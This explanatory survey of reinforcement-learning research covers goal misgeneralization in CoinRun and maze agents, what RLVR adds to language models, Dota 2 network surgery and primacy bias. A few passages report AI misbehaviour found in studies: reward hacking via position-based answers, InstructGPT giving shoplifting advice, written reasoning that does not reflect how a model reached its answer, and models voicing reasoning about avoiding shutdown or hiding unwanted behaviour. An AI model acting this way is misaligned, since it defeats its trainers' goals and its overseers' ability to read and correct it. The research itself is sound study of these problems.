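An agent could instead ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the standard CoinRun agent. Whenever the agent was uncertain which action to take, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose for it.

Help improved the results, but the agent mostly asked for it at the end wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better. The researchers then tried a program that detects unusual observations, and it did about as well as asking at random.

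To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The first received the screen and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the CoinRun agent's internal representation of the screen, and it asked more often when there was no coin. They suggest that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all, because it never needed to.

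Asking for help doesn't require knowing the wrong goal in advance, but the agent has to notice that something relevant has changed, and someone who knows the right goal has to be available. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) provides a benchmark for agents that have to learn when to hand over control without any contact with the expert during training.

### Does a network have a goal?

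"Run right" may be only a habit of the network rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals, such as heading for a tall wall, might explain the same behaviour. To test this, they let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases. But PPO also trains a *critic*, which estimates the return. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall, so it had learned something different from the policy. The coin made no clear difference to the critic's estimates.

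Shah and colleagues define a goal through behaviour, so their definition doesn't require an internal representation or a desire. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well. However, several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. The agent had trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 new mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, so the choice depended partly on the maze. For example, the agent was more likely to go to nearby cheese.

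In the middle of the network, 11 of 128 groups of numbers tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the numbers in those 11 groups with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising one of the network's 32,768 numbers at this stage often sent the agent towards a location the researchers had chosen, although they couldn't send it everywhere.

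This agent therefore has an internal representation of a target that affects where it goes, so "goal" here means something more concrete than a description of its behaviour. But the agent doesn't pursue one fixed goal in every maze. The CoinRun agent may not even represent the coin, perhaps because it could always find the coin by running right, while the maze agent had to locate the cheese within a region.

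### Language models and ambiguous examples

The same ambiguity can arise without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown numbers that the model had to ask for. It then handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples fit both "ask for what you don't know" and "always ask something first".

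The cause is harder to identify in a commercial model. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative from harmless questions, for which informative answers were good. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers as well, in which case the feedback itself was wrong.

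*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reproduces the CoinRun set-up more closely by training models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always A. The models learned to choose by position instead of correctness, and their behaviour also changed on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. The title uses the term "reward hacking", but the paper's own comparison to the coin fits better because A was the correct answer to every training question.

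Earlier training can influence which goal a model learns from ambiguous examples. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) about a charter of principles. They then fine-tuned it only on examples where following the charter and maximising profit led to the same action. After fine-tuning, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers had to know which goal they wanted, but they could train for it without examples in which the two goals conflicted. The method was less reliable when the documents only described a behaviour and neither training stage included direct examples of it.

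## Mathematics problems: what reinforcement learning adds to a language model

CoinRun's levels did not determine which goal an agent would learn. A mathematics problem leaves less room for learning the wrong goal, because a program can check the final answer and reward it only if it is correct. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains language models on tasks that can be checked this way, mostly in mathematics and programming. Much of the ability of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, comes from RLVR.

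Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) clearly makes models answer more questions correctly. Researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

### One round of training

Training starts from a *base model*, the language model as it stands before the reinforcement learning begins. Each action is the choice of the next token, and the reward comes only at the end of a response. One round has four steps:

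1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, for example 16. Each contains some reasoning and a final answer. They differ because the model picks its tokens at random, according to their probabilities.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training algorithm calculates each response's *advantage*, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average.
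4. The algorithm adjusts the network so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Many of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. In GRPO, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the rewards of the whole group. With 16 responses, this gives:

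| Correct responses | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

Training strongly reinforces a correct answer when correct answers are rare. But if all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

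If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the chance that a group of 16 responses contains at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^{16}$. That is 81% when $p = 0.1$, but only 1.6% when $p = 0.001$. To reach 81% when $p = 0.001$, each group would need about 1,700 responses. The people who choose the questions and the group size therefore partly decide what the model can find.

### How far a KL penalty lets the model move

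Designers often add a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the base model. It might seem that this penalty is what stops a model from learning anything new. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives response $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after training. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

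To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y q(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Replacing $q$ by $\pi^*$ in the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second is never negative, and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results.

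Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 1% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1. Correct responses gain a factor of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$, and wrong ones a factor of 1, so the success rate at the optimum is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 22{,}026}{0.99 + 0.01 \times 22{,}026} \approx 99.6\%$$

Even a base success rate of 0.1% would rise to about 96% at the optimum. But with a base rate of 0.1%, 98.4% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer, so training would rarely move the model towards that optimum. In this example, the limited number of samples restricts the model far more than the penalty does.

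Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash?* that at such an optimum every correct response to a question becomes more likely by the same factor, so no question is harder to solve than before. When real training makes some questions harder, the cause must be something the proof leaves out. For example, the proof assumes unlimited samples and treats each question separately, whereas in practice one network answers them all.

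### One attempt or hundreds

To measure what a model can solve, researchers use *pass@k*, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k with a large $k$ also includes questions the model rarely solves.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has two questions. The base model answers the first correctly 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time, while the trained model answers them correctly 90% and 0% of the time. Training has raised pass@1 from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each question, the base model almost certainly solves both and the trained model solves only the first, so pass@256 has fallen from 99.7% to 50%.

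Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per question. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the questions than the trained model when each had 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of mathematics with pictures gave similar results.

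The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, themselves and followed its progress:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training questions | Pass@256, training questions | Pass@1, new questions | Pass@256, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

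After 450 steps, pass@256 on the 821 new questions had fallen by 5.2 percentage points, or about 43 questions. Most of the drop came later in training. In a comparison of six algorithms that used GRPO's results from step 150, three of the other five algorithms had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on these questions.

On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at sampling solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new ones.

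A model with hundreds of attempts may hit the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six questions and the trained model for four of six, but six questions are too few to say much. The programming results are more convincing on this point, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

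They also found that the base model gives a high probability to the trained model's responses, but they tested only two AIME questions. That is weak evidence for their broader claim that all the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models.

They attribute the limit to the size of the action space. A response can be thousands of tokens long, so a model that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. Starting from a base model makes correct answers frequent enough to reinforce, but it also keeps nearly all the samples close to what the model already does. Human recordings had the same two effects for the Minecraft agents.

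*Distillation*, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, can get around this limit. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more questions than its base model, no matter how many attempts were allowed. DeepSeek-R1 had supplied solutions that the distilled model didn't have to find itself.

### Questions gained and questions lost

Pass@k gives one total, which can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Wu and colleagues instead compare the models question by question. They count a question as within a model's reach if at least one of its sampled responses passes the check. A question that both models solve is *preserved*. If only the trained model solves it, training has expanded the model's reach, and if only the base model does, training has shrunk it.

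For most models, they sampled 4,096 or 8,192 responses to each mathematics question. They sampled 1,024 or 2,048 for most other questions, and up to 16,384 for puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection. If none of 8,192 responses is correct, the true success rate is below 0.037% with 95% confidence. "Out of reach" therefore means very rare, not impossible, because a language model assigns every text some tiny probability.

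| Trained model | Parameters | Preserved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

After reinforcement learning, every model could still solve the large majority of the questions its base model could solve, but it lost the ability to solve more questions than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 could still solve 93% of the questions its base model could solve, and only 2% of the questions it solved were ones the base model could not.

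Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, a run of 8,192 attempts will contain a success only 63% of the time, so two runs of the same model would often disagree about such a question. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't easily explain 48 against 175, though it could explain 16 against 23. The 14-billion-parameter models also had fewer attempts and a smaller set of questions, so the table doesn't establish that losses shrink as models grow.

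Results on the Reasoning Gym puzzles depend heavily on the number of attempts. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. In leg counting, it must add up the legs of all the animals in a list.

| Attempts | Graph colouring (20 points), base | Graph colouring, ProRL | Leg counting, base | Leg counting, ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
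| 1 | 0% | 88.1% | 4% | 28% |
| 16 | 4.4% | 100% | 16% | 30% |
| 128 | 24.7% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 1,024 | 40.6% | 100% | 40% | 30% |
| 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% | – | – |

In graph colouring, training turned a model that almost never solved the puzzles into one that almost always did. The base model failed to solve a tenth of the puzzles even after 4,096 attempts. In leg counting, the trained model solved no more problems after its second attempt, and the base model eventually solved more than it did when given more attempts.

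Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example solutions. They applied each method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for the reinforcement learning. With one attempt at each Minerva question, the DAPO model scored 40.8% and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model solved 55.1%, the fine-tuned model 66.9%, and the original model 63.2%. The fine-tuned model covered more questions than the DAPO model on five of the six benchmarks. The study compared complete training recipes, so the difference may come partly from the example solutions and not only from how each method learns.

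### The case for new abilities

Liu, Diao and colleagues, who developed ProRL in 2025, argue that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. ProRL starts from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and adds several measures to GRPO to keep the model exploring. One is dynamic sampling, which skips groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect and draws more questions until the batch has enough groups with mixed results. Yue and colleagues report that dynamic sampling needs three to six times as many responses per batch. Another measure replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty from time to time, so that the penalty stops pulling the model back towards its starting point.

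According to Wu and colleagues, the ProRL team argues that coverage shrinks only in specialised fields where the base model is already well trained, and that RLVR can greatly expand reasoning elsewhere. The graph-colouring result supports this, and the split between subjects partly supports it. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained only 9 mathematics questions but 39 others. However, it lost 62 mathematics questions and 113 others, a net loss in both groups. Four members of the ProRL team also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, so the two sides of the dispute overlap.

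The measured gains also depend on how answers are checked. Base models often gave a correct Reasoning Gym answer in a format that the checking program rejected, while ProRL had learned the format by training on these puzzles. Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts and made the checker more tolerant, so their results aren't directly comparable with ProRL's original ones. They suggest that some of the remaining gains come from format. Others may come from combining steps that the base model could do separately but rarely got right all at once.

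Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested that second explanation directly. If a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$$

If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, the probability becomes $0.7^5 \approx 0.168$, about 70 times higher. Even if the model has learned no new kind of step, it can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before.

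To avoid problems the models might have memorised, the researchers invented four small algebraic systems. In one, the model adds letters position by position and starts again at A after Z, so A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They used GRPO to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

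The researchers selected the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these at least once in eight attempts, and their success rate on the problems they solved averaged about 60%. The product of the accuracies on the separate steps predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

This result qualifies the no-signal calculation. A group of 16 attempts at the five-step problem has only a 4% chance of containing a success when the model gets each step right 30% of the time. Practice on single steps can raise that chance to 95% without any reward for a five-step problem. Questions that teach the model nothing at first may therefore become useful later, if designers include easier questions that train the same skills. Salimans and Chen's agent similarly learned the end of Montezuma's Revenge before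 it had to play the beginning.

Here too, the gains came with losses, as the Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had already mastered. The Qwen models mostly avoided this. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the objective, which rewards average success and doesn't protect any particular skill.

Wang and colleagues also cite three studies from 2025 that used synthetic tasks to separate simple skills from combinations of them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues describe how a model that can apply two functions separately learns to apply one to the result of the other. Cheng and colleagues studied a similar step from simple to combined skills, and Park, Kaur and Arora used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. According to Wang and colleagues, these studies found large increases in pass@k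 after training, whereas Yue and colleagues measured decreases.

### What would count as new

Much of the disagreement is about the word "new". Yue and colleagues don't count a solution as new if the base model would eventually produce it. Wang and colleagues count an ability as new if the base model fails in 128 attempts and the trained model succeeds regularly, though they accept that RLVR may add no new knowledge.

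Whether the five-step problem counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets. With a success rate of 0.0024, the base model has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts in Wang and colleagues' test, so a trained model that solved the problem would probably count as having a new ability. With the 8,192 attempts that Wu and colleagues allow for mathematics, the base model would almost certainly succeed at least once, and the problem would count as preserved. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither experiment refutes the other.

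Which description is more useful depends on how the model will be used. A student who asks a question once gets little benefit from a correct answer that turns up once in 400 attempts. A mathematician with a proof checker could run thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, and so might prefer the base model. The two descriptions also lead to different predictions about further training. If RLVR only sharpened what the base model could already do, training would stop helping once the model reliably answered every question the base model could solve. If it makes combinations reliable, and these become parts of longer combinations, progress could continue for much longer.

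The starting model also matters. Wu and colleagues tested a small model, OLMo-2-1B, with only 256 attempts per question. After RLVR, it solved 83 mathematics questions that it had not solved before, but failed 104 that it had. About a tenth of the questions it solved were new, a far larger share than for the bigger models. A model with weaker training has more left to learn, although the smaller number of attempts also makes more questions look out of reach at first. Wu and colleagues doubt that RLVR could teach advanced reasoning to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They also cite a finding by Shao and colleagues that models can improve even when the rewards are partly random or wrong, which suggests that some training brings out abilities already present.

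Pass@k has critics. Wu and colleagues describe a proposal by Wen and colleagues to count a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. RLVR looks better by this stricter measure than by pass@k, because base models reach some of their correct answers through faulty reasoning.

Most of the coverage measurements come from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues also report some results at 32 billion, which follow the same pattern. None of these experiments covers the much larger models that leading companies train with far more computation, so they can't show what RLVR adds at that scale. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually let a model go beyond what its base model can do.

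### How training loses variety

A model can only discover a different solution if it still tries different things. Researchers measure variety with *entropy*, which for answers with frequencies $p_1, p_2, \dots$ is

$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

If all the answers are the same, the entropy is 0. Two equally common answers have an entropy of 0.69, and five have 1.61.

Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question from models of up to 32 billion parameters. In the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, training with DAPO raised average accuracy from 43.0% to 61.3% and cut the entropy of the final answers from 1.61 to 0.61. But the entropy of individual tokens rose from 0.18 to 0.29, so the model became less predictable from token to token while reaching fewer different answers. A designer who monitored only token entropy would have thought that exploration was increasing.

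Most mathematics questions have one correct answer, so a model's answers have to become less varied as it gets better at them. Lower answer entropy is harmful when the model settles on a wrong answer and stops producing the right one.

Making the model more random after training doesn't undo this. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until its entropy matched the base model's. It then solved slightly more questions when given many attempts, but still fewer than the base model. Sampling 32 responses per question during training, instead of 8, raised pass@128 somewhat. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The same kind of penalty had preserved the Minecraft agent's imitated skills, but designers can't assume that it will also preserve variety.

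Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, trace part of the problem to words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often start a new line of reasoning. When a response containing one of these words is wrong, training makes the word less likely, and after many such updates it rarely appears even as an unlikely alternative. Rewarding entropy directly, the obvious remedy, made training collapse even sooner in their experiments, because it also raised the probability of words that make no sense in context, such as "cost" in the middle of a proof.

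The method protects only plausible alternatives. Suppose the next token is "so" with probability 0.90 and "wait" with probability 0.08, and twenty irrelevant words share the remaining 0.02 equally. The method discards all twenty because each has less than 2% of the top token's probability, which is 0.018 here. It rescales the other two probabilities to about 0.92 and 0.08, and adds a penalty if training pushes either of them towards zero. The penalty applies only when the sampled token is unlikely, has survived the filter and belongs to a response with a negative advantage.

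With this method, Qwen3-14B-Base reached an average accuracy of 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 percentage points above the best earlier method. A 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for about 3,000 steps. However, average accuracy doesn't show whether a model can still solve questions that it rarely gets right. To test whether a method remedies lost coverage, researchers need to give the model many attempts at each question.

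DAPO limits the damage by letting unlikely tokens gain more probability in each update, and another method does so by training only on the 20% of tokens where the model is least certain. Huang and colleagues argue that such methods are meant to keep overall entropy high but don't check which alternatives are worth keeping. A novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge can have the same weakness.

### What the reward leaves free

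RLVR usually checks only the final answer. Two responses with the same correct answer then earn the same reward, whether the reasoning is careful, vague or irrelevant, just as the CoinRun agent earned the same reward for seeking the coin as for running right. Anyone who reads a model's reasoning to learn how it reached its answer is therefore assuming that the reasoning reflects that process, which the reward doesn't check.

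Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties of the reasoning a model writes before its answer. To test whether the model uses the reasoning, they cut the text off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its answer with the probability after the full text. If the two probabilities are close from the start, the reasoning has little effect. To test whether the text is clear enough for someone else to follow, they removed the answer from it and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if the second model gives the same answer both times.

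When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks, the influence of its reasoning on its answers fell in 19 of them, and the clarity of that reasoning fell in 17. Both improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. On a task that involves rearranging a matrix, accuracy improved while the written reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results.

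A small amount of supervised training on good examples before RLVR raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also helped, with no loss of accuracy. But designers then have a new proxy to monitor, since a second model may recover an answer even when steps are missing.

The reward also doesn't measure how the model behaves on questions outside mathematics and programming. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think 76 prompts on topics such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. Another language model judged whether each answer expressed power-seeking reasoning. The share that did was 38% just before RLVR, 46% after 200 steps and 12% at the end. The final fall is better supported than the early rise, which was a difference of only six prompts, because two judging models agreed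 on just 69% of the labels on average. Testing only the version from step 200 would have suggested that RLVR increases power-seeking reasoning.

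## Dota 2 and Go: changing a game player after training

Designers often want to change an agent that already works, for example to give it a new action or fix a weakness. OpenAI did this more than twenty times while training OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a *hero*, a character with its own abilities. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions per hero.

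*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that trained for ten months, almost entirely by playing itself, and beat the world champions in April 2019. It played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once.

### What the designers decided for the agent

Hand-written rules, or scripts, made four kinds of decision:

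- the order in which each hero improves its abilities;
- which items to buy;
- which items to keep ready for use;
- where to send the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop.

The designers started with a small set of learned actions and gradually replaced scripts with learned control. Each replacement allowed better play in principle, but the agent sometimes quickly learned never to use a new action, so it didn't discover the rare situations in which that action helped. Berner and colleagues believe that the agent could have played better without the remaining scripts, but they kept them because the agent was already superhuman.

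The reward also contained many of the designers' opinions about good play. Winning earned each hero 5 points, and destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold, so 1,000 gold was worth 6 points at the start of a game. All rewards except the one for winning shrank as the game went on, by a factor of $0.6$ every ten minutes. After 45 minutes, 1,000 gold was worth about 0.6 points.

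A setting called *team spirit*, $\tau$, controlled how much the heroes shared. If a hero earned $\rho_i$ and the team's average was $\bar\rho$, the hero received

$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns 5 and the other four earn nothing. With $\tau = 0.3$, the first hero receives 3.8 and each of the others 0.3. With $\tau = 1$, all five receive 1. The designers started $\tau$ at 0.3, so that heroes could learn from the results of their own actions, and later raised it to 1.

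They modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but its guarantee that the best policy stays the same doesn't apply here. In a small experiment, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, but it needed much more training. At that level of play, the extra rewards mainly saved time. The experiment doesn't show how the extra rewards affected the final agent's style.

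### Surgery on a trained network

Dota 2's publisher released new versions of the game during the project, and the agent's designers kept adding observations and actions. Training a new agent after every change would have cost too much, so the designers converted the old network into one that fit the new observations and actions but behaved the same way, then continued training. They call this *surgery*.

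To add an observation, they gave it a weight of zero. If part of the network computes $y = 2x_1 - x_2$, the enlarged version computes

$$y = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0 \cdot x_3$$

The output is the same for every value of $x_3$. If the new observation is useful, training moves its weight away from zero.

Adding a unit inside the network takes more care. Suppose the unit computes $h = wx$ and adds $vh$ to the output. If $e$ is the rate at which the training error changes with the output, the gradients are

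$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = e\,h \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = e\,v\,x$$

If both weights start at zero, both gradients are zero and the unit never learns. The designers therefore chose the incoming weight $w$ at random and set only the outgoing weight $v$ to zero. The unit has no effect at first, but $v$ can change immediately.

This method couldn't preserve behaviour exactly when they doubled the network's memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units, because the memory feeds its output back into itself. They gave the new connections small random weights, as large as possible without noticeably reducing the agent's skill.

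New actions also change the games the agent learns from. When the designers replaced the script for "buyback", which brings a dead hero back for a price, with learned control, the agent used the action badly. It then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused buyback. The designers solved this by using learned buyback in a small share of training games and slowly raising that share to 100%. If the agent's skill fell, they went back and raised the share more slowly.

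Surgery worked better for adding parts to the network than for removing them. Obsolete observations stayed in the network with constant values. An abandoned experiment with team spirit left behind 128 learned numbers that no longer carried any information about the game. When a team member set them to zero, the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one. Berner and colleagues suggest that training had not produced this improvement because it raised the win rate but hardly changed the shaped reward.

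### Starting again with the final set-up

After the championship match, the designers trained a new agent from scratch, called Rerun, with the final network, observations and actions.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Period of training | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computation for network updates, in petaflop/s-days | 770 | 150 |
| Share of games won against the other | Under 2% | Over 98% |

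(A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second.) Rerun was still improving when the designers stopped training it. It had clearly overtaken the agent they had repeatedly altered, using about a fifth of the training computation.

Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than the fresh agent, Rerun, reached. Early choices may have held OpenAI Five back, but Rerun also benefited from what the designers had learned. It trained on the final version of the game throughout and followed a simpler schedule of training settings, while OpenAI Five went through many experiments, some of which failed. With one run of each kind, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the old network.

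Surgery was a reasonable choice. Retraining from scratch for two months after each of the twenty changes would have taken 40 months, although the designers would probably have made fewer changes in that case. They also couldn't have started with the final set-up, because they worked it out during the project.

Starting with everything at once also caused a problem. Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its owner dies, and anyone can pick it up. OpenAI Five received it late in training and had no trouble learning. When the designers made it available in Rerun, the agents' skill fell as they began to use it, but kept improving if the item was banned. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made individual rewards too unpredictable, and that OpenAI Five avoided this because its heroes shared all their rewards by then. So the order of changes can matter, and introducing a change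 earlier can make learning harder.

### Too much practice on early experience

Other experiments isolate the effect of an old network. Many agents keep their past steps in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly. This reduces the amount of new experience they need, but they train most on the earliest steps. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines the *primacy bias* as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

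"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" shows that training too much on early experience can impair later learning. In one experiment, two agents had to learn to make a simulated four-legged robot run. One trained normally. The other collected 100 steps, updated its network 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then trained normally. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million new steps.

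Nobody would train an agent like that in practice, so the researchers also tested a milder case, in which an agent updated its network nine times per step. It performed poorly, but when they gave its replay buffer to a fresh agent with the same settings, the fresh agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent had collected useful experience but couldn't learn from it. In another task, balancing a pole, an agent made no progress even though it had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts. More exploration wouldn't have helped either agent much, because their buffers already contained the experience they needed.

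As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues gave the last layers of the network new random weights at regular intervals and kept the replay buffer. In small networks, they reset every layer. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps.

| Learning algorithm and tasks | Score without resets | Score with resets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 | 26% |
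| SAC, simulated movement from measurements | 501 | 656 | 31% |
| DrQ, simulated movement from pictures | 569 | 762 | 34% |

Each score is the average of the middle half of the results. The evidence is weakest for SAC, because the 95% confidence intervals with and without resets overlap. Resets helped most when agents updated their networks many times per step. They brought no major benefit in tasks where the original agent already did well, such as making a simulated cheetah run.

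Berner and colleagues had noticed a related problem in Dota 2. Using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of early training, and using it eight times might prevent the agent from ever playing competently. They aimed to use each piece about once.

### Units that stop responding

Individual units of the network may explain part of this. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) score each unit by dividing its average activation (the size of its output) by the average for its layer. If four units have average activations of 3, 1.9, 1 and 0.1, the layer's average is 1.5 and their scores are 2, 1.27, 0.67 and 0.07. With a threshold of 0.1, the last unit is *dormant* because its score is below the threshold.

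Many networks use units that output zero whenever their combined input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every observation, its gradient is also zero, so training can't adjust its incoming weights. Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant (inactive) units in DQN, the Atari agent, rose steadily during training, and that dormant units tended to stay dormant. Changing the type of unit helped only slightly.

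The main cause seems to be that the agent's training targets keep moving. Q-learning trains the network towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $Q$ is the network's own estimate of an action's value. Suppose a step earns a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the estimate for the next state rises from 2 to 5, the target for the same step rises from 2.8 to 5.5.

Sokar and colleagues tested this explanation with image classification, where they could control the targets. The number of dormant units fell during training when the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time the researchers shuffled them. They then trained Atari agents on a fixed set of recorded games. Dormant units still accumulated with the usual moving targets, but became fewer with fixed random targets. Changes in what the agent has to predict therefore matter more than changes in its experience.

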